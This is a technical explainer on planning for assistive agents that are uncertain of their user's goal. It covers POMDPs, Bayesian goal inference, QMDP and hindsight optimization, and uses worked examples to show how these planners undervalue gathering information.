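# Planning for an assistant that is unsure of its user's goal: QMDP, tree search and the neglect of information gathering

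## The problem: helping before the goal is known

Assistance under goal uncertainty is the problem of helping someone without knowing what that person wants. When someone steers a robot arm with a joystick, for example, the arm's software has to start helping while the person could still be reaching for any of several objects on the table. Similarly, a desktop assistant offers shortcuts to folders before the user has got near one. If the assistant waits until the goal is obvious, most of the work is already done, but if it guesses at once, it may work toward the wrong goal. *MindZero* (2026) describes the same trade-off for helpers that watch a person assemble coloured blocks in a grid world, where late inference leaves little to help with and an early wrong guess brings large penalties when the helper has to revise it.

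Researchers in robotics and AI treat this as planning under uncertainty. The assistant keeps a probability for each possible goal and picks the action with the highest expected value, counting everything that follows. In principle this also settles when to help, because the plan can include holding back, asking, or making a move that serves several goals. In practice, finding the best plan takes too much computation for all but small problems, so builders use approximations such as QMDP, which works out each action's value as if the goal were known and then averages over goals. Many of these approximations give the wrong weight to actions that reveal the goal.

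### A POMDP with one hidden part

The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a model of step-by-step decisions in which part of the state is hidden. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, cut it down to fit an assistant and call the result a hidden-goal MDP. Written in costs, so that lower is better, it has these parts:

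- x, the situation: everything that both user and assistant can see, including the user's latest action.
- g, the goal: what the user wants. It stays fixed throughout, and the assistant cannot see it.
- u and a, the actions of the user and of the assistant. Doing nothing counts as an action.
- T, the probability of each next situation, given the present one and what the two of them do.
- C(x, a, g), the cost of the assistant's action a in situation x when the goal is g.
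- π(u | x, g), the user model: the probability of each user action, for each goal and situation.
- b(g), the belief: the assistant's probability for each goal.

The assistant's belief stays small if we assume that the user's goal is fixed and the situation is fully visible. Fern and colleagues regard the second assumption as a convenience that a builder can drop. Under both assumptions, a belief over three candidate goals is just three probabilities that sum to one, however long the interaction has lasted. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) explain in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* that these probabilities are enough to plan with because a correctly computed belief captures everything the history of actions and observations can tell the assistant about the hidden state.

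Let V(x, b) stand for the lowest expected total cost from situation x and belief b onward. Then

V(x, b) = min over a of [ Σ b(g) · C(x, a, g) + expected V(x′, b′) ]

where the sum runs over goals. The first term is the immediate cost, averaged over the goals. The second is the cost of everything afterwards, and it depends on b′, the belief the assistant will hold after seeing what happens next. If an action tends to leave the assistant with a sharper belief, later decisions can fit the goal better and the second term falls. The size of that fall is the value of information.

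The formula does not separate actions that gather information from actions that do the task. Kaelbling and colleagues emphasize this, since in general every action does some of both. For example, a robot that stops to ask for directions loses time, and a robot that drives into a dead end learns something about the route.

### What one push on a joystick tells the assistant

After each user action the assistant updates its belief by Bayes' rule:

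b′(g) ∝ π(u | x, g) · b(g)

It multiplies the old probability of each goal by the probability that a user with that goal would have done this, then rescales so that the results sum to one. All the work is in the user model. A common choice is the noisily rational or Boltzmann model, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, use for a robot arm and describe as widely used in shared autonomy, the field in which a person and a robot jointly carry out a task whose goal only the person knows. In costs it reads

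π(u | x, g) = exp(−β · Q(x, u, g)) / Z

Q is the total cost the user expects from taking action u now and then acting sensibly toward g. Z makes the probabilities sum to one. The number β sets how reliably the user picks low-cost actions. At β = 0 the user acts at random, and as β grows mistakes become rare.

Suppose a cup stands to the left of the robot's hand and a box to the right, and the assistant gives each a probability of 0.5 of being the goal. The user can push the joystick left, forward or right. In this example, β = 1 and the costs are as follows.

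| User's push | Cost if the goal is the cup | Probability | Cost if the goal is the box | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2 | 0.665 | 4 | 0.090 |
| Forward | 3 | 0.245 | 3 | 0.245 |
| Right | 4 | 0.090 | 2 | 0.665 |

The user pushes left. The probability that the goal is the cup becomes 0.5 × 0.665 / (0.5 × 0.665 + 0.5 × 0.090) = 0.88. If the user had pushed forward, the belief would have stayed at 0.5, because that push is equally likely under both goals. An action is evidence about the goal only if the user would have been more or less likely to take it with a different goal. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states more generally that the change in belief depends on the human's entire policy as well as the observed action.

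The result also depends strongly on β. With β = 0.5 the belief rises only to 0.73 after the same push, and with β = 2 it rises to 0.98. An assistant that overestimates its user's precision will therefore become confident too early, and a planner that treats the belief as correct will act on that error. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, warn of another cause of overconfidence. If the software infers the goal from where the arm has travelled, it counts its own help as evidence and becomes more confident in the goal it already rated most likely. To avoid this, they compute the probabilities from the user's inputs alone.

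A Boltzmann model with a single parameter doesn't fully describe real users. Fern and colleagues use the model as a starting guess and correct it with the actions they see a particular user take. *More Than Irrational* (2025) also treats the user's memory limits as hidden. Its assistant infers how fast a simulated user forgets, and it learns to rarely intervene when the user has a good memory.

### Asking, watching, and setting up a telling move

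An assistant can ask about the goal, but asking takes time and attention and is useful only if it improves later decisions. The textbook example is the tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward of 10 behind the other. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. Listening gives a reward of −1 and points to the correct door 85 percent of the time. Starting from even odds, the best long-run policy is to keep listening until the agent has heard the tiger two more times behind one door than behind the other. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, the margin rises to five. How much an assistant should ask therefore depends on how reliable the answers are and how bad a mistake would be.

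Watching takes no extra effort from the assistant, because the user is acting anyway. Fern and colleagues expect it to be enough in many applications, because people head for what they want and their first few actions often rule out most of the alternatives, even if the assistant does nothing. In those cases, a planner can ignore the value of information and lose little. Watching fails when the early actions look the same for every goal. If the cup and the box are both far away in roughly the same direction, the user pushes forward in either case, and the assistant watches a dozen pushes without learning which object the user wants.

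The assistant can also act so that the user's next move reveals more about the goal. For example, it might bring the hand to a spot between the cup and the box, where the user's next push has to go towards one or the other. Javdani and colleagues describe information gathering in shared control as moving the user to where actions for different goals differ most. They are also wary of it. Earlier work suggests that people find it frustrating when a system treats them as an oracle, and Javdani and colleagues see it as an advantage of their own method that it never opposes the user in order to learn.

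Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State*, built a planner that deliberately acts to gather information about a person. In their example, an autonomous car has to estimate whether the driver in the next lane is attentive. It would learn little by staying in its own lane, so it nudges toward the other one. An attentive driver brakes or speeds up to avoid it, while a distracted driver carries on. In simulation and in a user study, the probing car identified the driver's state more accurately than a car that only watched. For shared autonomy, they anticipate a robot that commits to one goal to see whether the user objects, but they leave open how much of this people will tolerate.

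Sadigh and colleagues' planner scores an action by how much it reduces the entropy of the belief, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, plus a weighted term for the task itself. Entropy reduction differs from the value of information because entropy falls by the same amount whether or not any later decision depends on the answer. Someone therefore has to tune the weight by hand, and Sadigh and colleagues do not claim to solve the underlying POMDP any better. The formula for V has no weight to tune. It favors a nudge if the later penalties avoided exceed the penalty for the nudge itself, including annoyance.

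### Why exact planning is out of reach

A complete plan has to name an action for every belief the assistant might reach, and each belief comes from some history of actions and observations. With three actions and two possible observations after each, there are 7,776 histories after five steps and about 60 million after ten. The number of plans grows even faster, because a plan needs a choice at every branch. Kaelbling and colleagues count the plans for t steps by raising the number of (t − 1)-step plans to the power of the number of observations, then multiplying by the number of actions. In this example, that gives 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, about 14 million for four and about 618 trillion for five. Exact algorithms discard most of these as never useful, but this helps only to a limited extent. Kurniawati (2021) recalls in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes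 (POMDPs) and Robotics* that before sampling methods arrived, most benchmark problems had fewer than 30 states and the best solvers needed many hours for them. By contrast, the shared-control system of Javdani and colleagues works with continuous positions and picks an action 50 times a second.

The theory offers no general way around this. Finding the best policy is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022) notes that finding a policy within a fixed margin of the best is also PSPACE-hard. Fern and colleagues proved that the worst case is no easier when only the goal is hidden, even if the result of every action is completely predictable, because the user's choices can supply all the randomness. They add that their proof relies on a rather perverse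 user, whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help.

An assistant may be able to plan better when its user reveals more about the goal. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) shows that near-optimal planning takes only somewhat more than polynomial time if a single observation always allows a guess at the full state that is right with at least some fixed probability ρ. An assistant that sees everything except which of n goals is the true one can guess at random and be right with probability 1/n, so a short list of goals meets the condition. The rewards in the theorem depend on what the planner observes, so costs that depend on a hidden goal would need some adapting. The exponent in the time bound grows with 1/ρ, and so with the number of goals if the assistant guesses at random. The result is encouraging about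 how planning time scales, but the method is far from fast enough to respond to joystick input in real time.

All of this takes the user's behaviour as given. If the user also adapts to the assistant, the model becomes an assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes as a two-player game with a shared reward that the assistant is initially uncertain about. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) proves that when such games repeat, approximating the best joint play beyond a factor of 1 − 1/e, about 63 percent, is also intractable.

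### The drinks example

The following problem is small enough to solve by hand and is useful for testing planners. An assistant serves the same user five drinks. The user always wants tea or always wants coffee, each with probability 0.5. Each wrong drink carries a penalty of 4, and a right one carries none. Before any serving, the assistant may ask which drink the user wants. Asking carries a penalty of 3, gets a true answer and uses up no serving. Except where a variant changes this, the user does not react to the drink and the assistant does not see the penalty, so serving a drink teaches it nothing.

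In POMDP terms, the situation is the number of servings left, the goal is tea or coffee, and the assistant's actions are to serve tea, serve coffee or ask.

If the assistant never asks, its belief stays at 0.5. Each serving then has an expected loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2, whichever drink it picks, and five servings have an expected loss of 10. If it asks first, it loses 3 for asking but gets every drink right, so its total loss is 3. The answer lowers the expected loss from the servings from 10 to 0, so the value of information is 10.

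The assistant gains less from asking the longer it waits. The total is 5 if it asks after one serving, 7 after two and 9 after three. Asking just before the last serving gives 11, which is worse than never asking, because the question adds 3 and can then prevent only one expected loss of 2.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the assistant's belief as well as the number of servings. If the assistant initially gives tea a probability of 0.9, serving tea five times has an expected loss of 5 × 0.1 × 4 = 2, which is less than the loss from asking. The two options break even at 0.85. A free hint as strong as the joystick push, which moved the belief from 0.5 to 0.88, would therefore make asking not worthwhile, because serving the likelier drink five times would then have an expected loss of about 2.4.

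## Computing a QMDP policy

QMDP requires less computation than exact planning because it ignores the assistant's future beliefs. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995) introduced the method for POMDPs in general in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*. The planner calculates the value of each action as if the whole state would be visible from the next step onward, then averages these values, weighted by the current belief. The name combines Q, the usual symbol for the value of an action, with MDP, the Markov decision process that remains when the whole state is visible. An assistant must solve one such MDP for each possible goal.

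### The procedure

The first two steps can run before the user arrives:

1. For each goal g, solve the planning problem of an assistant that knows g.
2. Store the resulting cost Q_g(x, a) for every situation x and assistant action a.

The other three repeat for as long as the interaction lasts:

3. Observe the user's action and update the belief b by Bayes' rule.
4. For each action a, compute the average Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a) over the goals.
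5. Take the action with the lowest average, then return to step 3.

The stored costs satisfy

Q_g(x, a) = C(x, a, g) + expected V_g(x′), where V_g(x′) = min over a′ of Q_g(x′, a′)

The expectation is over random events in the world and the user's next action, which follows the user model for goal g. To find these costs, a program can start with V_g at zero everywhere, compute the right-hand side for every situation and action, and repeat with the new V_g until the values converge.

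Most of the computing happens in step 1. According to *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014), each pass takes time proportional to the number of actions times the square of the number of states. Because the goal never changes, an assistant can solve a separate problem for each goal. With four goals, this takes a quarter of the work of solving one large problem whose state includes the goal, if the program checks every pair of states. Spaan (2012), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, contrasts the difficulty of POMDPs with that of MDPs, which are P-complete and so can be solved in polynomial time.

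The assistant has very little left to compute during the interaction. Four goals, 10,000 situations and five actions make a table of 200,000 numbers, but each decision uses only 20 of them. The assistant multiplies each by the probability of its goal and adds up the results for each action. If it revises its user model, it must solve the known-goal problems again, because every Q_g depends on the user's behaviour.

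### Averaging over goals or betting on one

A simpler rule is to take the best action for the most likely goal. Spaan describes the general version, which acts for the most likely state, and notes that it completely ignores the uncertainty in the belief. Predict-then-act assistance is similar but more cautious, since it helps only once confidence in the most likely goal passes a threshold.

Acting for the most likely goal can be a mistake even when the right action is obvious. Suppose a user wants coffee with probability 0.4, green tea with probability 0.3 and black tea with probability 0.3. The assistant can switch on the coffee machine or the kettle, and the wrong choice incurs a loss of 1. Coffee is the most likely goal, but switching on the coffee machine has an expected loss of 0.6. QMDP picks the kettle, which has an expected loss of only 0.4 because it is right for both kinds of tea.

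QMDP can also pick an action that isn't best for any goal. We can add hot chocolate to the drinks example, with a penalty of 1 whichever drink the user wanted. With five servings left, the known-goal costs and their averages are as follows.

| Action | Cost if the goal is tea | Cost if the goal is coffee | Average when tea has probability 0.5 | Average when tea has probability 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
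| Serve tea | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Serve coffee | 4 | 0 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Serve hot chocolate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Each number covers all five servings, but only the first action adds anything to it, because an assistant that knew the goal would get every later drink right. When tea and coffee are equally likely, QMDP serves hot chocolate. An assistant that acted for the most likely goal would never serve it, because hot chocolate is second best for both tea drinkers and coffee drinkers. QMDP switches to tea once the probability of tea passes 0.75.

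Whether a good compromise exists depends on the situation. Javdani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot hand and two objects. If both objects are ahead of the hand, moving forward helps with either, so the robot can assist even when both goals are equally likely. If the hand is directly between the objects, moving toward one means moving away from the other, so the robot assists more only as one goal becomes more likely.

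### Why the estimate is too low

The QMDP formula comes from swapping a minimum and an average. Let J(a, π, g) be the expected total cost when the assistant takes action a first and then follows policy π, and the goal is g. A policy here is a rule that picks actions from what the assistant has seen, so it cannot depend on the goal directly. The lowest cost the assistant can really achieve after starting with a is

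min over π of [ Σ b(g) · J(a, π, g) ]

Now move the minimum inside the sum, so that each goal can have its own policy:

Σ b(g) · [ min over π of J(a, π, g) ] = Σ b(g) · Q_g(x, a)

This second quantity can't be larger than the first, because the swap only adds options. We could still use the same policy for every goal. The inequality holds for every first action, so it also holds when we take the minimum over first actions. The QMDP estimate is therefore a lower bound on the optimal cost. In papers that maximize rewards, the same argument makes it an upper bound.

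QMDP still requires the first action to be the same for all goals. Dropping that restriction as well gives the MDP approximation, Σ b(g) · V_g(x), which is never higher than the QMDP value and is often useless for choosing an action. In the drinks example it equals zero, because an assistant that knew the goal from the start would make no mistakes. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that, for a single planning update, the QMDP result lies between the exact result and the MDP result.

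The estimate is easy to confuse with the cost of following the policy. Since no policy can beat the optimal one, the three quantities always stand in this order:

QMDP estimate ≤ optimal cost ≤ actual cost of the QMDP policy

In the original drinks example, without hot chocolate, they are 2, 3 and 10. The estimate is 2 because it assumes one uncertain serving followed by four correct ones. Asking costs 3, so the QMDP assistant serves a drink instead. It learns nothing from doing so and faces the same comparison before every later serving, so it never asks.

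A builder can measure the policy's actual cost by simulating many runs and averaging their total costs. Each run draws a goal from the belief, generates the user's actions from the user model, and follows steps 3 to 5 to the end. If the average is close to the QMDP estimate, the policy must be close to optimal. A wide gap is harder to interpret, because the policy may still be optimal. If the assistant in the example had no option to ask, the estimate would still be 2 and the actual cost still 10, but no assistant could do better than 10.

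*Tighter Value-Function Approximations for POMDPs* (2025) describes the QMDP bound as common in the literature because it is tractable, but usually loose. In one of its examples, the looseness changes the decision. An agent has to make a guess, and the optimal value is 0.5. One action only postpones the guess, but QMDP gives it a higher value than guessing now because the calculation assumes that the agent will know the answer by then.

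All of this assumes that the user model is right and that step 1 uses it correctly. If a builder computes Q_g for a clumsier user than the real one, the estimate can exceed the true optimum, so it is no longer a bound.

### Hindsight optimization

In shared autonomy, QMDP is often called hindsight optimization, a term that originally meant something broader. Chong, Givan and Chang (2000) developed the method in *A framework for simulation-based network control via hindsight optimization* to control computer networks, where the main uncertainty is future traffic. Their controller uses a traffic model to generate many possible futures, called traces. For each trace, it finds the best control given advance knowledge of the whole trace. It then averages the results and picks the action with the highest average utility. They report that the method was effective in tests on scheduling several classes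 of traffic and on congestion control. Chang's *On-line sampling-based control for network queueing problems* develops the technique further as a sampling method for decision processes that may be only partly observable.

For an assistant, a trace would contain the goal and the outcome of every later chance event, including each slip of the user's hand. QMDP reveals only the goal, so the assistant still has to allow for bad luck that hindsight optimization would let it avoid in each imagined future.

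This can lead to a different choice. Suppose the assistant knows that the user wants tea. It can make the tea by hand at a penalty of 1.5, or walk over to two machines and try one of them. Each machine independently jams half the time, a jam carries a penalty of 4, and there is no time for a second attempt. Using a machine therefore has an expected penalty of 2, so the assistant should make the tea by hand, as it does under QMDP. Hindsight optimization plans for each imagined future as if the assistant knew which machines would jam, so it counts a penalty only in the quarter of futures where both do. Walking to the machines then appears to have an expected penalty of 1, and the assistant chooses to walk.

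The two methods give the same estimates if the goal is the only thing the assistant can't predict and the traces represent each goal in proportion to its probability. The first condition requires actions with deterministic results and a user who always does the same thing for a given goal and situation. The drinks example meets both conditions. In other problems, the hindsight estimate, averaged over enough traces, is at or below the QMDP estimate, so it can be a looser lower bound on the optimal cost.

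Hindsight optimization also does its computing during the interaction. With ten actions and 30 traces, a planner must solve 300 separate problems before each decision, although each involves no chance and so is easier than the original. In *Improving Determinization in Hindsight for On-line Probabilistic Planning*, Yoon, Ruml and colleagues report that the approach was surprisingly successful in probabilistic planning but required a great deal of computation, and they propose ways to improve it. QMDP needs less computation when there are few enough goals to solve for each in advance.

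### The first tests

Littman and colleagues compared QMDP with several other simple methods, including ones that learn action values by trial and error in simulation. All the methods found near-optimal policies on a set of very small problems from the earlier literature. The researchers then tried a somewhat larger and noisier problem with 57 states, in which a robot with unreliable sensors must find its way through a building. None of the methods solved it alone, but a combination that started from the QMDP values and then adjusted them by learning in simulation did well.

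These results give mixed support for using QMDP in assistants. The robot was unsure of its own position, which changed with every move and was hard to tell apart from others using its sensors. An assistant is unsure of a goal that stays fixed, and an ordinary user keeps providing evidence about it. But success on tiny problems does little to show how well QMDP will do when that evidence is slow to arrive.

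### The first assistants

Fern and colleagues used the QMDP rule for their hidden-goal model. They observe that when several goals are about equally likely, the rule often leads the assistant to do nothing, since most actions that help with one goal hinder another. For problems too large to solve even when the goal is known, they also give a rule that needs less computation. For each goal, the assistant simulates the user model to estimate the cost of taking one action and then leaving the user to finish alone. It then averages these costs, weighted by its belief, as before. Because this rule assumes the assistant gives no further help after that action, its estimate is not a lower bound on the cost.

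They tested their assistants in two game-like environments with human subjects. In one, the user crossed a grid to collect resources and had to open a door at every square, and the assistant tried to open the right door first. In the other, the user cooked dishes from ingredients on closed shelves, and the assistant could help with the steps of the recipe. In a third test, on a real desktop task, the assistant suggested folders to save the user clicks. In all three, the assistant substantially reduced the user's effort with modest computation.

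Fern and colleagues also proved a guarantee for a narrower kind of assistant, one whose suggestions the user accepts if they help and can easily ignore otherwise. If it always suggests the action the user is most likely to want, then compared with an assistant that knows the goal, its expected loss is at most the entropy of the initial belief. For eight equally likely goals, that is three wasted suggestions. When each goal determines the user's next action, the bound holds because each wrong suggestion lets the assistant rule out goals that held at least half the probability. The user has done something the assistant rated no more likely than its suggestion, so the goals that fit that action held at most half. Such an assistant does well without planning to gather information, because its mistakes do little harm and each one narrows down the goal.

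*CAPIR* (Nguyen, Hsu and colleagues, 2011) applies the same approach to video games. In its test game, a player and a computer-controlled dog hunt ghosts in a maze. Only the player can shoot, and the ghosts run away, so the dog has to help surround them. In a maze with 100 squares, a single plan for the whole game would have to cover 10 billion combinations of positions for the player, the dog and three ghosts. *CAPIR* instead solves a separate problem for each ghost, with a million combinations per problem, and treats the ghost that the player is chasing as the hidden goal.

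CAPIR allows the goal to change during play, because players change their minds. Before each Bayesian update, the system assumes an 80 percent chance that the player is still after the same ghost and a 20 percent chance that the player has switched. If the belief over three ghosts is 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, and a switch is equally likely to be to either of the other ghosts, this step alone lowers the leading probability to 0.73. The dog can therefore adapt quickly when the player switches ghosts. For k ghosts and |A| joint actions of player and dog, tracking the player's intention takes time proportional to k² + k|A| per move.

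The dog then picks the action with the highest belief-weighted value. These values are less complete than the Q_g above, because each is calculated as if the player will pursue one ghost to the end, and it leaves out the ghosts that remain afterwards. CAPIR keeps the QMDP rule for choosing actions, but its values no longer give a bound on the value of the whole game.

Twenty graduate students played each of five levels twice, once with the CAPIR dog and once with a dog controlled by an expert from the research team, without knowing which was which. On the first three levels, players rated the CAPIR dog as good as or better than the expert more than half the time, and games took about as long with either dog. On the fifth and largest level, games took only 4.3 percent longer on average with the CAPIR dog.

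The dog did worse on the fourth level, where the player could take the same route toward any of the three ghosts. The dog needed several turns to work out which ghost the player was heading for, while the human expert recognized it sooner. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to the layout and the dog's uniform initial belief. The rule for choosing actions may also have contributed, because it gave no value to moves that would make the player's next step easier to interpret.

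## What QMDP gets wrong about information

QMDP assumes that the assistant will know the goal after its next action, whichever action it takes, so an action that really does reveal the goal gets no credit for doing so. QMDP therefore underestimates how much worse the assistant will do if it stays uncertain, though this error is usually described, less exactly, as undervaluing information.

### The missing cost

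An assistant that is unsure of the goal can never expect to do better than one that knows it, and it usually does worse. The difference is the cost of uncertainty:

D(x, b) = V(x, b) − Σ b(g) · V_g(x)

The first term is the optimal cost, and the second is the average of the known-goal costs. D is zero if the assistant is certain of the goal, or if the same plan is best for every goal it still considers possible.

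The QMDP estimate of an action includes the immediate cost and the known-goal costs that follow, but it leaves out D. If the assistant takes action a and then plans as well as possible, its expected cost is

true cost of a = QMDP estimate of a + expected D(x′, b′)

where x′ and b′ are the situation and belief after the action. If the missing term were equal for all actions, QMDP would still choose correctly, however large the term was. It chooses badly only when some actions leave the assistant with much more costly uncertainty than others.

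### QMDP as least expected regret

We can also write the QMDP rule in terms of regret. For a known goal g, the regret of an action is the extra cost of taking it now instead of the best action for g, if the assistant makes no mistakes afterwards:

R_g(x, a) = Q_g(x, a) − V_g(x)

QMDP picks the action with the lowest expected regret, Σ b(g) · R_g(x, a). This is the same choice as before, because using regret subtracts the same amount from every action's average.

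The regret form shows when QMDP will ask a question. Suppose asking changes only what the assistant knows. An assistant that already knew the goal would gain nothing from the answer, so the regret of asking equals the penalty for asking, whichever goal is true. QMDP therefore asks only if this penalty is lower than the expected regret of every other action. The number of later decisions that would benefit from the answer does not affect this choice.

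In the drinks example, an assistant that knows the goal incurs no penalty, so regrets and penalties are equal. The table below gives the figures for five servings left and even odds. It adds an option, waiting, which carries a penalty of 0.5, reveals nothing and uses up no serving.

| First action | QMDP estimate | Expected cost of the uncertainty that remains | True best cost |
|---|---|---|---|
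| Serve tea or coffee | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Ask | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Wait | 0.5 | 3 | 3.5 |

QMDP estimates the penalty for asking correctly, because the assistant will know the goal afterwards. But it underestimates the penalty for serving without asking. After serving one drink that way, the assistant still has four to serve and the same even odds about the goal. Its best option is then to ask, which adds a penalty of 3 that QMDP leaves out.

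### When the answer would pay off later

Without the option to wait, QMDP would not ask even with 100 servings, and its expected loss would be 200. A correct planner would ask whenever at least two servings remained, because two servings without asking have an expected loss of 4.

If asking carried a penalty of only 1.5, QMDP would ask at once and get every drink right. In this example, it asks exactly when the answer's expected benefit on the next serving alone outweighs the penalty. This makes it a poor fit for lasting preferences, where one answer could improve many small decisions but the benefit to any single decision is too small to justify asking.

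### When a delay is cheap

Once waiting is an option, QMDP chooses it, because each wait loses 0.5, which is less than 2 or 3. Waiting leaves the belief and the number of servings unchanged, so the assistant faces the same choice and waits again. After 20 waits it has served no drinks and lost 10, as much as it would expect to lose by serving every drink without knowing what the user wants.

Adding the option to wait can also ruin a plan that was optimal. If asking carries a penalty of 1.5 and the only alternatives are tea and coffee, QMDP asks. If it can also wait, at a penalty of 0.5, it keeps waiting and never asks. In simulation, the runs would never finish, and the QMDP estimate would stay at 0.5. A deadline would end the waiting, as would a user who revealed the goal without being asked.

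### When the information is several steps away

Now suppose the assistant can neither ask nor wait, but the user's order is pinned to a board two steps from the counter. Each step carries a penalty of 1.2, walking uses up no serving, and the assistant can serve only at the counter. Walking to the board and back carries a total penalty of 4.8, less than half the expected loss from serving without knowing the order. An assistant using QMDP never sets out, because QMDP assumes that it will know the goal after one step and can then turn back. QMDP therefore estimates a loss of 2.4 for taking the first step, which is more than the 2 it estimates for serving.

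Shorter or easier steps don't necessarily solve the problem. With a penalty of 0.6 per step, QMDP estimates a total of 1.2 for the first step out and the step back, and the assistant takes the first step. One step from the counter, it has learned nothing and has to choose again. Going on to the board would now add an estimated 1.8, for one more step out and two back, while turning back would add 0.6, so it turns back. At the counter its belief is unchanged, so it sets out again, and it keeps walking back and forth without ever reaching the board.

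If the board were only one step away, the same rule would take the assistant there, and it would read the order. QMDP can make a one-step detour if the step loses little enough reward. On a longer detour, it has to choose again before it has learned anything, and turning back then looks better than going on. A robot arm has the same problem if it needs several moves to reach a spot where the user's next push would show which object they want.

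### Overrating a noisy answer

An assistant that plans with QMDP can also ask too many questions, because QMDP assumes that the answer will reveal the user's goal, even if the answer is only slightly more reliable than a coin toss.

Suppose each question in the drinks example carries a penalty of 1.5, but the answer is right only 55 percent of the time, with independent errors. QMDP asks because 1.5 is less than 2, the expected loss from serving a drink now. It keeps asking until the expected loss from serving the likelier drink falls below 1.5, which happens once that drink's probability passes 0.625. This requires three more answers for one drink than for the other, which takes 8.8 questions on average. By then the penalties for asking total about 13.2, and the assistant is still only 65 percent sure, so it expects to lose another 7.1 on the five servings. The total expected loss is about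 20, twice that of never asking.

The endless waiting comes from the same error. QMDP assigns the same value to a wait at 0.5 as to a question at 0.5 that gets a perfect answer.

### Does QMDP ever gather information?

Several writers state flatly that planners of this kind never gather information. In *Sidekick Agents for Sequential Planning Problems*, Macindoe (2013) makes this claim about computer-controlled companions in video games, which have to work out what a human player is trying to do. Macindoe's example is a contestant who must choose between two boxes, one of which contains a pot of gold, and who can pay a penny to find out which. A contestant who already knew would never pay the penny, so Macindoe argues that a planner built on plans for such a contestant will never pay it either.

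A planner that takes the best action for the most likely state would not pay the penny, but QMDP would. Picking a box at random misses the gold half the time, so its expected regret is half the value of the gold. Paying has a regret of one penny wherever the gold is. QMDP therefore pays if the gold is worth more than two pence.

The tiger problem of Kaelbling and colleagues is a harder test. The game restarts after each opening, with the tiger behind a random door, so an agent that always knew where the tiger was would earn 10 on every turn. Listening gives up that 10 and loses 1, so its regret is 11. Opening a door that is safe with probability p has an expected regret of 110 × (1 − p), because the safe door earns 10 and the tiger's door loses 100. The two regrets are equal at p = 0.9, so QMDP listens until it is more than 90 percent sure.

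QMDP acts optimally in the tiger problem, the best-known example of a problem that requires information gathering. If listening is right 85 percent of the time, an agent that starts from even odds is 85 percent sure where the tiger is after hearing it once and 97 percent sure after hearing it twice on the same side. QMDP therefore opens a door once it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, as the best long-run policy does.

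QMDP listens in the tiger problem because the penalty for opening the wrong door is so large that the next decision alone justifies listening. It opens a door only when it is more than 90 percent sure where the tiger is. Kaelbling and colleagues found the same threshold for an agent with only one decision left, but QMDP applies it on every turn. If listening is right only 65 percent of the time, QMDP opens a door when it has heard the tiger four more times on one side than on the other, which makes it 92 percent sure. The best policy waits for a lead of five. Over a long run without discounting, opening at four averages −0.80 per turn, compared with −0.62 for opening at five. QMDP stops listening too early partly because opening a door restarts the game, so what the agent has heard is no longer useful. QMDP ignores this loss because it assumes that the agent will know where the tiger is in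 the next round.

Reducing the penalty makes QMDP stop listening. If the tiger's door gives a reward of −10 instead of −100, the expected regret of opening a door at even odds is 10, just below the 11 for listening. QMDP therefore opens a door every turn without listening and earns an average of 0. An agent that listened once before opening each door would earn an average of 6 every two turns, or 3 per turn.

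QMDP therefore does sometimes take actions that gather information, but never for the sake of the information. In the tiger problem, if we replaced listening with an action that also earned −1 but revealed nothing, QMDP would choose it just as readily when the tiger was equally likely to be behind either door. QMDP listens because listening puts off a dangerous choice for a small penalty, and the information is a side effect.

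### A theorem about informative actions

Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, state the common claim that QMDP neglects information gathering as a theorem. They define an informative action as one that provides an observation but is not part of the best plan for any known state. They conclude that if the information is worth more than the action costs, QMDP, hindsight optimization and similar planners fall short of the best plan by at least the difference. They suggest looking for such actions before choosing a planner, since finding one doesn't require solving the full POMDP.

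Asking in the drinks example fits the definition. The value of information is 10 and the penalty for asking is 3, so the theorem predicts that QMDP does at least 7 worse than the best plan. This is correct, since QMDP loses 10 and the best plan loses 3. With a penalty of 1.5, the theorem predicts a gap of at least 8.5, but this is wrong because QMDP then asks and its plan is optimal.

The argument depends on the false premise that these planners take only actions that are optimal for some known state. A planner that acts for the most likely state does take only such actions, because it copies its action from the plan for that state. QMDP can take other actions, as its choice of hot chocolate showed. The proof compares the informative action with acting immediately, but it doesn't show that the planner will reject the informative action.

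The theorem's usefulness also depends on how the value of information is measured. Arora and colleagues define it as the rise in value from an observation, compared with the value of the best policy beforehand. This measure doesn't help if the best policy is allowed to ask. In the drinks example, the best cost is 3 beforehand and 0 after an answer, and the difference can never exceed the cost of asking. The theorem is useful only if the starting point is a plan that doesn't use the informative action, as it is in Arora and colleagues' numerical example.

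The paper illustrates the theorem with its own version of the tiger problem. The reward is 100 for opening the safe door, 0 for opening the tiger's door and −1 for listening, which is always accurate. According to the paper, the planners under discussion will never listen, so they have only a 50/50 chance of opening the right door. Whether this is true of QMDP depends on what happens after a door opens.

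If opening a door ends the game, each door has an average value of 50. Listening has a value of 99, because the agent loses 1 and then expects to choose correctly. An agent using QMDP therefore listens, contrary to the paper by Arora and colleagues. They give opening a door a value of 100, but that is the value under the looser MDP approximation, which lets the agent choose a different door depending on where the tiger is.

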